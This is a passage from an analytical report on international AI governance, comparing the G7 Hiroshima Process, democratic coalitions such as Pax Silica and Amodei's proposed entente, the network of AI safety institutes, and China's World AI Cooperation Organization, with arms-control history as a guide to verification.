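Japan has worked hardest to spread the Process beyond the G7. In May 2024 its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched a Friends Group for states that support the code and principles. The group began with 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries and one region as of October 2025, and by August 2026 the group had 69 countries and the EU. A Partners' Community for companies and other organisations, which includes Anthropic and the World Economic Forum, grew from 26 members to 52 in the year to October 2026.

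Members of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group do not have to share the G7's political system. Vietnam, a one-party state, joined in December 2024. Members also take on no obligations. At their second meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026, they adopted an action plan of workshops and similar projects, which the group described as voluntary.

The Process does not meet either part of the definition of a club, because members accept no firm obligations and get almost nothing that outsiders lack. Anyone can read the reports, and any organisation in any country can file one. Members of the Friends Group gain invitations to meetings, some technical help and a little diplomatic credit. Joining requires almost nothing of a state, so even a tiny benefit is reason enough to join, and the group's 70 members are weak evidence of how much any of them values the rules.

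Seventy governments now support a code that the G7 and the EU drafted, and having written the text gives the G7 governments one advantage over the others. 春夏冬 sees a similar gain for Japan in the October statement. If the G7 builds on existing work, Japan can bring a framework it already runs, whereas a new institution would start a new contest over design and leadership. Companies contribute to these discussions, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that governments still make the decisive choices across international AI bodies, even when the result is only soft law, meaning commitments that no court can enforce.

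Governments could add a club good without creating many new institutions. They might buy AI only from companies that had filed a report, or count a report as part of the evidence that a company meets national rules. Because nobody checks the reports, though, a valuable benefit would reward companies for writing good reports as much as for good practice. The "trusted partners" scheme would be worth far more to a state than a place in the Friends Group, but its value would come from American models, and the US government could set the terms without reference to the Hiroshima code.

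### The case for soft rules

Defenders of the Process reply that it should not be judged by its power to punish. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that AI changes too fast and in too many directions for any single authority to govern. Many overlapping forums can try different approaches at once, and if one fails the others carry on. A small group can agree first and then bring in more countries. Loose groups of engineers, companies and officials have set the internet's standards this way for decades, with no central government in charge. Kerry and colleagues admit that the internet is also a warning, since its openness helped harmful material spread and engineers had to add security afterwards.

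The history of the Process supports part of this. The G7 produced a code in five months. Fifteen months after opening the questionnaire, the OECD rewrote it to cover AI agents without seeking approval from any parliament. Organisations from India and Romania, which are outside the G7, have filed reports alongside OpenAI. No binding instrument on frontier AI has been accepted by so many governments so quickly, and the United States would probably not have joined a strict treaty.

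The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, reached two frontier developers that the purely voluntary Hiroshima process had missed. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a recognised way to meet duties that the AI Act imposes on them anyway. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, and so did Mistral, which has never filed a Hiroshima report. xAI, which has not filed one either, signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act if it sells its models in Europe.

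The two approaches can also work in sequence. The G7's questionnaire has already given organisations in eleven countries practice in describing their risks under common headings. A government that wanted to go further could require the largest developers to answer it and send inspectors to check their answers.

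## Coalitions of democracies, and whether members must share values

The G7 governments are all democracies, and some writers want a coalition of democracies because they think this common ground would make deeper cooperation on a dangerous technology possible. American foreign-policy scholars developed the idea for questions of war and peace years before anyone applied it to AI.

### From the Princeton Project to the techno-democracies

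In September 2006 the Princeton Project on National Security, directed by G. John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter, proposed a Concert of Democracies. Unlike a concert of powers, it would admit only democracies and have a charter. Members would promise not to use force against one another, to hold regular multiparty elections, and to guarantee civil and political rights through independent courts. They would also accept that other countries may act when a government fails to protect its people from an avoidable catastrophe. States would select themselves for membership by making these pledges. Ikenberry and Slaughter wanted to reform the UN first. If that failed, the concert could approve military action by a large majority, without a Russian or Chinese veto.

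John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, campaigned for a similar League of Democracies. He lost, and no later administration built one.

Supporters can point to the decades after 1945 as evidence that a coalition of democracies can work. Engelsberg Ideas' *How to renew world order* describes the partnership of the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia as an "Atlantic concert of democratic states", held together by common ideas about democratic government and collective security as well as by alliances. Roosevelt's original plan for the UN, by contrast, relied on Stalin's continued cooperation, which soon ended. But shared values may not fully explain the Atlantic partnership, since Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and fear of the Soviet Union gave every member a reason to cooperate whatever its values.

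The 2020 Foreign Affairs essay *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* narrowed the idea to technology. Jared Cohen, then head of Google's Jigsaw unit, and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that China and other autocracies were using technology to strengthen their power while democracies responded separately and late. They proposed a "T-12" of Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group would start informally, share information about risks such as Chinese telecoms equipment, and coordinate on supply chains and technical standards.

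Cohen and Fontaine chose countries that were both democratic and strong in technology, but they left out the Netherlands and Taiwan despite both countries' hold on the chip supply chain.

### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known proposal for a coalition of democracies on AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no reason to think AI favours democracy by itself, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He argued that democracies would therefore have to work deliberately to gain the upper hand, through a coalition he called an entente.

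In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies first gains a lead in AI by securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying rivals' access to chips and the machines that make them. Amodei thought even a temporary lead might be enough. The coalition then uses its lead to gain military superiority (the stick), while offering the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy (the carrot). Amodei compared this offer with Atoms for Peace, the American programme that O'Keefe later took as the model for his chip club. As more countries accept, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated.

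He expected the adversaries to accept the same bargain eventually because they would have no better choice. They could "give up competing with democracies" and share the benefits, or stay poor by comparison and face a stronger opponent. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He also warned that the plan would be very difficult and would need wise decisions about balancing threats and rewards.

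Invented numbers can illustrate how the bargain should work. Suppose that leading the world in AI would be worth 100 to a rival government, that it has an even chance of getting there, and that the drawbacks of racing amount to 20. Racing is then worth 30, so the government would reject an offer of shared benefits worth 15. If chip controls cut its chance to one in four, racing is worth only 5, and the offer becomes the better choice. Military superiority also lowers the value of racing by making it more dangerous, while generous sharing raises the value of the offer.

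The offer works only if the rival believes it. Once the rival has stopped racing, it cannot punish the coalition for breaking the deal. If its leaders think there is only a one-in-four chance that the coalition will keep its word, the offer is worth less than 4 to them, and they will keep racing. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it grows stronger. The entente makes the problem worse by announcing that it wants to spread democracy, because China's leaders would have to trust a militarily superior coalition to leave the Communist Party in power.

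The Soviet precedent is also inconclusive. Reformers in Moscow had already begun to change their own system, and many Russians later saw the terms of the 1990s as a humiliation. Vladimir Putin's governments have spent two decades trying to overturn those terms.

Offering countries benefits for joining is more promising, at least for those not competing to build frontier AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a 2026 intergovernmental session on AI whose organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A coalition that shared computing power and skills would attract many governments, though they might accept the same help from China.

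### Pax Silica

The nearest thing to an entente that governments have built is Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in Washington on 12 December 2025, the date given by Hudson Institute (2026). Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* puts the signing a day earlier and lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which signed later, among the founders.

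Qatar and the Emirates had joined by the end of January 2026. India signed in February, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting, and the surprise was how quickly it decided, according to *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026). Germany, Greece and the Netherlands announced that they would take part at a second Washington summit in June. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to join the same week, which would bring the total to 24 countries, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that relays Western reports. The EU signed separately, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August, a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), listed 25 signatories.

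The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. They "encourage" joint projects, "intend" to strengthen security cooperation, and say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology. They also expect to coordinate against dumping and other "non-market" practices, which is how Western governments usually refer to Chinese industrial policy. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no penalties. It is not an agreement on AI safety, since it doesn't cover testing models or limiting what companies may train.

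In fact the group leans against strict AI regulation. At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI.

On 15 November 2026 ten governments added a San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reproduces the State Department's list of signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed on two categories to protect. Sensitive technologies include the goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft could give a hostile state military or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy systems and data networks that the supply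 chain relies on. Five proposed working groups would put the agreement into practice. The signatories did not adopt a common list of controlled items or a binding export regime against China, as 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out. A Chinese commentary, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), nevertheless attacked them for building an "exclusive small circle".

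Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, makes the best case for Pax Silica. It combines a common declaration with separate deals between Washington and each partner, so the United States can draw on each country's strengths. Bean admits that by mid-2026 it had produced few tangible results. Among them are a training scheme with Stanford University and Pax Pass, a project for partners that "ship high-value AI supply chain products through Panama", in the words of its American founder, Jacob Helberg (The National, 2026). Pax Pass would track cargoes in real time, and Bean thinks the data could also help enforce export controls. He warns that the effort will suffer if partners do not receive clear benefits.

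The same problem follows from club theory. A state that signs the declaration gains goodwill in Washington, but it still has to negotiate separately for chips, and it can break its promises without losing anything the declaration gave it. Membership grew quickly because joining requires little, as with the Hiroshima Friends Group.

Pax Silica includes autocracies (Qatar, the Emirates and Kazakhstan), and its members speak of an order based on "trust, technological complementarity, shared interests" without mentioning democracy. Canada, a G7 democracy, attended the launch only as a guest, and Bean reports that critics in mid-2026 were still complaining about its exclusion. Each member has something the supply chain needs, such as Dutch lithography machines, Gulf money and energy, or Panama's canal. Taiwan also takes part, which a concert that included China would not allow.

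### The network of safety institutes

Governments have cooperated on the dangers of AI mainly through public testing bodies. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU declared that they wanted their institutes to cooperate. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which did not include China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

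Members take on no binding duties. They compare methods and run joint tests. In the first, several institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in set-up could change the results. Governments need this work before they can agree on any limit, because two laboratories that score the same model differently cannot say whether it has exceeded that limit.

The network has survived a change of purpose. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into CAISI, with more attention to national security and competition with China. That December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. All three new names dropped the word "safety". In October 2026 the G7's chair still listed the network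 among the tools that ministers could use.

Here too, members share an ability more than a political system. Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties, rates Kenya and Singapore as partly free. Singapore has led joint tests, and no one seems to have treated its form of government as a reason to exclude it.

### Whether trust requires similar political systems

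Supporters of admitting only democracies seldom spell out their full argument. They hold that cooperating on a dangerous technology requires trust, because each side must give up advantages and reveal secrets while the other could profit from cheating. They also hold that trust requires similar political systems. Governments that answer to courts, a free press and rival parties find it hard to cheat in secret, and democracies do not fear conquest by one another. On this view, only democracies can cooperate closely on frontier AI. The political scientist Charles Lipson gave the argument about openness its fullest scholarly treatment in *Reliable Partners* (2003), where he argued that outsiders can judge a democracy's promises more easily and that its leaders find those promises harder to abandon.

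The United States and the Soviet Union did not need similar political systems to agree on arms control. In 1972 the two governments, which trusted each other very little, limited their long-range missile launchers and missile defences. They used satellites to check compliance, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each side kept inspectors permanently at the gates of a factory in the other's country.

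The record also contains the worst case of cheating in the history of arms control. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then expanded a secret germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the violation in 1992. The Soviet Union also cheated on missile defence by building a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, but it behaved very differently when the other side could see what it was doing. American satellites found the radar in 1983, and Moscow eventually agreed to take it down.

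Frontier AI is currently closer to the biological case, because outsiders cannot observe a training run by satellite. This is a reason to doubt that the United States and China could agree on deep limits soon, but the obstacle is the lack of verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping an agreement. People who think members must share values can answer that openness is a kind of verification, since a programme with tens of thousands of workers would have been much harder to hide in a country with investigative reporters and congressional hearings. That is a good point, but other arrangements might partly replace democracy's practical value in exposing violations.

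Democracies have hidden dangerous technology from one another. In the 1960s Israel let American scientists visit its reactor at Dimona but concealed the underground plant where it separated plutonium for weapons. A close ally can also stop sharing. Britain had joined its wartime atomic research to the American bomb project, but in 1946 Congress barred further sharing. The United States restored full cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had built its own hydrogen bomb.

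The Concert of Europe also suggests that members need not share values, since its liberal and conservative members kept meeting despite their quarrel over revolutions. Shared conservative values did not keep Russia and Austria aligned either. Russia sent an army in 1849 to help Austria put down a revolt in Hungary, but six years later Austria threatened to join the Crimean War against Russia because their interests in the Balkans had diverged. The Concert does show that members need to agree on something, which in its case was the danger of another general war.

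### Democracies against each other since 2025

Shared values have not been enough to get democracies to agree on common rules for AI. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and criticised Europe's rules. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed along with France, India and dozens of others.

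The split has widened since. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Eight days later Euronews described the American alternative under the headline *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

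Washington has also used chip exports to put pressure on friendly countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close partners nearly free access to advanced chips and set limits for most other countries, including Israel, Poland and Switzerland. In May the Trump administration dropped the rule and announced a very large data centre project in the Emirates. In August Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes and regulations he thought unfair to American companies, a threat that could apply to much of Europe. On 8 December, four days before the Pax Silica launch, he said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. The United States had pressed allies to restrict their own sales to China, and they could reasonably ask what the common policy was.

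Europeans had the same suspicions about Pax Silica. France described it as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites, though the Commission had presented its signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Euronews, 2026) reported that before the San Francisco meeting, EU governments objected to vague definitions, possible limits on their freedom to regulate, and the American use of "superintelligence". On this small question of language, the EU is closer to Beijing, which had avoided the word in September, than to Washington.

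Shared values may still help. Europe's governments complain about American companies but still run much of their public business on American software, and none expects an American attack through it. Quarrels among democracies also tend to be reversible. Washington, for example, lifted its June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models within weeks. Similar political systems seem to make it easier to share sensitive things and to repair relations after a dispute, without giving governments the same interests in AI.

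### Tegmark's case against a race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, answered Amodei within days in *The Hopium Wars*. He accepts much of Amodei's hope for what AI could do but rejects the entente strategy, which assumes that whoever first builds far more capable AI will control it. Tegmark calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because he thinks researchers are much closer to building such systems than to knowing how to control them, so the winner would lose control too.

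Tegmark's alternative relies on self-interest rather than goodwill between Washington and Beijing. Once each government understood that an uncontrollable system would threaten its own power, it would impose safety standards on its own companies, for the same selfish reason it regulates medicines and aircraft. Both would then want to stop any third country from building what they had forbidden at home. Companies could still develop what he calls tool AI, which does a particular job and remains under human control.

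Supporters of the entente reply that democracies would gain nothing by holding back alone, because an autocracy might press ahead, and that a lead provides time. A coalition with a two-year lead could spend one year on safety and still be first. This argument holds if someone can use the lead this way. The actual lead over China is a matter of months, and the companies that hold it are racing each other as well as China. OpenAI cannot pause for a year on behalf of the democracies if Google will use that year to overtake it. Amodei returned to the question in a 2026 essay on the pace of AI development.

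Tegmark's argument also has a gap, because it requires both governments to believe in the danger at about the same time, and each to believe that the other does. Trump does not believe in it yet. Each side would also need a way to check that the other's secret laboratories were following the standards, a problem the biological weapons treaty never solved. A mixed strategy, in which the coalition kept its chip advantage but offered to trade part of it for limits that both sides could inspect, might address both men's concerns better than either man's approach alone. The coalition would have to make the offer while it still had the lead.

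### Carothers and the interests of democracies

Thomas Carothers, a scholar of democracy promotion at the Carnegie Endowment, had opposed the original idea in a 2008 paper, *Is a League of Democracies a Good Idea?* He argued that its supporters wrongly assumed that democracies had enough interests in common to act together on a wide range of problems. Democracies outside the West, such as India and South Africa, often voted against the United States at the UN. After the invasion of Iraq, many countries also saw an American president's talk of democracy as a cover for American power, so a league sponsored by Washington would start out under suspicion. He wanted the United States to choose its partners for each problem, whether or not they were democracies.

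Charles Kupchan argued against the league in Foreign Affairs the same year. He thought it would draw new dividing lines between democracies and other states and reveal how little the West could achieve without those states. Thirteen years later, he and Haass proposed a concert that would include autocracies.

A defender could reply that Carothers was criticising a body meant to handle everything from genocide to trade, and that a coalition confined to AI needs less agreement. Cohen and Fontaine had already cut the proposed membership from every willing democracy to twelve. But the disputes since 2025 are about AI itself, and they set the countries where the leading companies are based against those that mostly buy from them. Canada and France want guaranteed access to American models, while the United States wants to keep the right to withdraw it. Making any of these countries more democratic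 would not remove that conflict.

Pax Silica looks like the arrangement Carothers recommended, with partners picked for what they contribute to one problem. It has grown quickly as a result, though American officials have had to stop claiming that the group stands for democracy.

### Deciding who counts as a democracy

A group that admits only democracies must decide which states qualify. This proved awkward for President Biden when he invited about 110 governments to a Summit for Democracy in December 2021. He included Iraq, Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo, all of which Freedom House rated not free, but left out Hungary, an EU member, and Singapore, which has since become one of the more useful members of the safety-institute network.

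Experts also disagree about particular countries. India appears on almost every list of techno-democracies, but Freedom House has rated it only partly free since 2021. V-Dem, a Swedish research project that measures democracy, classes it as an electoral autocracy, meaning a state whose multiparty elections are not free and fair enough for it to count as a democracy. A coalition without India would lack the world's most populous country and a huge pool of engineers, but admitting it on strategic grounds would show other countries that the membership standard is flexible.

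Countries' values can also change. The Engelsberg essay lists Hungary under Viktor Orbán among the authoritarian models that liberal states must compete with, and argues that the democratic community has, for now, lost the United States as its leader. If that is right, Europe and Canada would have to rebuild the coalition without the United States, which owns most of the world's AI compute. They could defend the principle, but the group would have far less to offer and no way to keep a lead in AI.

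The Princeton Project proposed letting states select themselves by signing specific pledges. This avoids the need for a panel of judges, but a government willing to break its promises to its own citizens will readily sign. A narrower test would cover only safeguards that help expose cheating on an AI agreement, such as legal protection for employees who report a secret training run, courts that can order a company to open its files, and journalists who can publish what they find. Singapore and India might pass parts of this test that an ordinary democracy would fail, and inspectors could check most of it without deciding whether a country's elections were fair.

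## China's institutions and the choice between blocs

China invites states to cooperate on AI regardless of their form of government. The main institution it has created, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is open to any state, and its members include many that no coalition of democracies would admit. WAICO grew out of earlier statements of principle.

### From a statement to an organisation

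Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for partners in the Belt and Road, China's programme of building and lending abroad. The initiative was a declaration, with no members or staff. In it, China called on governments to respect other countries' sovereignty when supplying them with AI, and said that every country has an equal right to develop the technology, whatever its size or social system. China also opposed exclusive groups and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain, a day after the United States had tightened its controls on chip exports.

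BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, took up similar themes in a leaders' statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. The leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and more help for developing countries. India's support shows that these ideas appeal beyond China's close partners. It signed the statement seven months before joining the American-led Pax Silica.

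Later that July, Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at an AI conference in Shanghai, along with a thirteen-point action plan. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that is based in Shanghai and follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) notes, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the number of signatories has since reached 38.

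A state that signs a treaty of this kind is not usually bound by it until it ratifies. China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first member to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). WAICO has a treaty and a host city but is still being set up.

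SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives the fullest outside description of the agreement in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). WAICO has a Council, which makes decisions and can admit non-members as observers, and a Secretariat, which carries out the Council's decisions. WAICO's three tasks are building AI skills and capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI.

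SESEC named 37 members in August, with 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the G7, and only China has companies near the frontier. The members have nearly half the world's population by a Chinese estimate, but about 40% by national figures. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population.

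### Scoring WAICO against other bodies

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares WAICO with 14 other AI agreements, laws and bodies. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They finished their draft in June, a month before the signing, so they scored WAICO as China had proposed it.

Their breadth score runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body that any state may join. The development score runs from 0 to 2 and measures how much a body emphasises closing the gap between countries with and without AI. The formality score counts how many of five things a body has: a published founding charter, its own secretariat, a budget, a fixed list of members and voting rules. The orientation score is the sum of a body's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, minus its emphasis on rights and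 safety. Each of these five counts for 0, 0.5 or 1, so the total can run from −2 to +3.

| Arrangement | Breadth (0 to 1) | Development (0 to 2) | Formality (0 to 5) | Orientation (−2 to +3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | 1.00 | 2 | 1 | +2.0 |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | 1.00 | 2 | 1 | +1.5 |
| BRICS statement | 0.40 | 2 | 1 | +2.0 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | 1.00 | 2 | 3 | +1.0 |
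| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 1.00 | 2 | 3 | 0.0 |
| Global Partnership on AI | 0.50 | 1 | 4 | −1.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 0.30 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | 0 | 5 | −2.0 |

None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies made development a central goal, and six of the other seven did. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combined universal membership with a strong lean towards sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance and that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to anchor it.

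The finding about development is more secure than the finding that WAICO's position is unique, which rests on much smaller differences between scores. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state, and it would have had the same orientation score as WAICO if another reader had marked WAICO half a point lower on two of the five principles. No second team has scored the documents to see how often readers agree, though Guey and colleagues published their data so that others can try. They also scored WAICO from its sponsor's announcements but several of its rivals from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be narrower.

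They considered whether the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that works on the digital divide and admits every state, already fills the gap. They decided it does not, because it is a technical agency and not a general body for AI. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes WAICO's position sound less remarkable.

The signing has allowed a first check of their three predictions, and all three were right. WAICO's members are mainly developing countries, its agreement sets no political test for entry, and its membership overlaps little with the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly rich countries launched in 2020. Of the 37 members that SESEC named, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the partnership. But China had been courting developing countries for years, so the predictions were fairly safe, and their success lends little support to the idea of a second pole. WAICO's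 formality score would now be about 3, since it has a charter, a secretariat and a list of members.

### Who is left out

Guey and colleagues see two ways of building an international body for AI. One is a club, such as the Global Partnership, that admits states that already share certain values and is therefore smaller but more cohesive. The other is a body open to any sovereign state, such as WAICO, which can have more members but agree on less.

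The contrast is clearer in founding documents than in practice. The breadth score measures who may join, but the Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima Process has nearly twice as many members as WAICO. Vietnam belongs to both groups. Kenya, a founder of WAICO, also helped found the mainly Western network of AI safety institutes.

Good evidence still supports China's complaint that Western clubs exclude most of the world. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. When Li proposed WAICO, he warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, according to *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (Dzodin, 2025), a column in the state-run China Daily. Guterres made a similar argument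 in Shanghai, saying that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern the technology, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

This is an argument for an open body, but not necessarily one that China hosts. The UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva the same month, was open to every state. WAICO's added appeal is what China can supply. Chinese models are cheap to run and free to download, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead on governance would lack traction without them. China has also promised about 5,000 training places. After Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June, some governments may see China as the steadier supplier.

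China does not always act as though every state needs an equal say. It also takes part in a dialogue with the United States that does not include the other 37 members of WAICO. Guo called this dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### Influence without scrutiny

Critics doubt that WAICO can be neutral when China proposed it, hosts it and has nearly all its technical strength. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that WAICO can matter without replacing existing bodies. By training officials, bringing governments together and setting technical standards, it can gradually normalise China's approach, which members can then promote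 elsewhere. He thinks this approach gives the state control over information and puts little weight on human rights.

Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, gives the example of a Chinese language model that might avoid topics such as the right to protest wherever people use it. A ministry that built a public service on such a model could import Chinese censorship without meaning to. An open-weight model reduces the danger because engineers can retrain it, but a small government may not have the engineers.

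The commercial benefits to China are clearer. Shinan Hao, a scholar at Shanghai International Studies University, told Eco-Business that WAICO could give China a "first-mover advantage" in new markets (*China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*). One of WAICO's tasks is to match supply with demand, and China will be the main supplier.

Critics also object that WAICO does nothing to examine Chinese developers. None of its three tasks requires a company to test a model, report an incident or admit an inspector. WAICO rules on frontier developers would fall almost entirely on Chinese companies, so China has little reason to propose them, and members that want its help have little reason to insist. Chinese regulators review public chatbots before launch, but much of that review concerns political content. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute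 that studies Asia, notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into breaking their safety rules than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged better testing.

The criticism of China's organisation is fair, but it also applies to its main American counterpart, Pax Silica, which places no safety duties on American companies.

Blablová also suspects that WAICO mostly repackages projects China was already running with individual countries. If she is right, critics may be overestimating WAICO's influence, at least until it has its own budget and projects.

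### Whether "rival bloc" is the right name

WAICO is not a bloc in the usual sense of a group whose members act together against outsiders. Its tasks include no common trade policy or mutual defence, and its members have no obvious common opponent. Serbia, for example, is a candidate for EU membership, and Brazil belongs to the Global Partnership. WAICO is not a club either, since its members have accepted no substantial obligations and anyone can download China's open-weight models without joining.

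Even its openness has a limit. WAICO admits only states, which rules out Taiwan, since China does not regard it as one.

WAICO might come to act as a bloc at the UN. Basu expects China to use it to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions in UN negotiations. Guey and colleagues also think this reading fits best, and call WAICO a "caucus with an address". If the members voted together, their 38 votes would be about two-fifths of a simple majority in the General Assembly. But China's partners do not always follow its lead. Basu finds that developing countries use Chinese AI products and attend Chinese seminars without endorsing China's vision of state control. When he wrote in May, they had not backed WAICO either. They signed in July, but membership carries few duties, so signing is only a weak endorsement.

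"Caucus" is therefore a better name than "bloc" for now. That would change if China began to reserve valuable technology for members, and China is now building the legal means to withhold technology.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict companies' deployment of listed models abroad but would not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

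The list is not final, but exporters already have to register sales of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) in the newsletter ChinaTalk. In August, Chatham House had cited a Financial Times report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' models.

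China cannot take back models that people have already downloaded, such as Kimi K3, but it could withhold their successors. Models fall behind within months, so this possibility is a real threat to a country that depends on Chinese releases. China's 2023 initiative criticised controls that disrupt the supply chain. American controls are much stricter and reach further, especially on chips, but a government choosing between the two suppliers now has to consider that either might cut it off.

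China has not announced easier licences for WAICO members. If it did, access to its newest models would become a club good, and members would have more reason to accept obligations in return. Chinese companies might also, for their own reasons, stop releasing open-weight models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that free models attract users but leave developers with almost no profit.

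### Belonging to both camps

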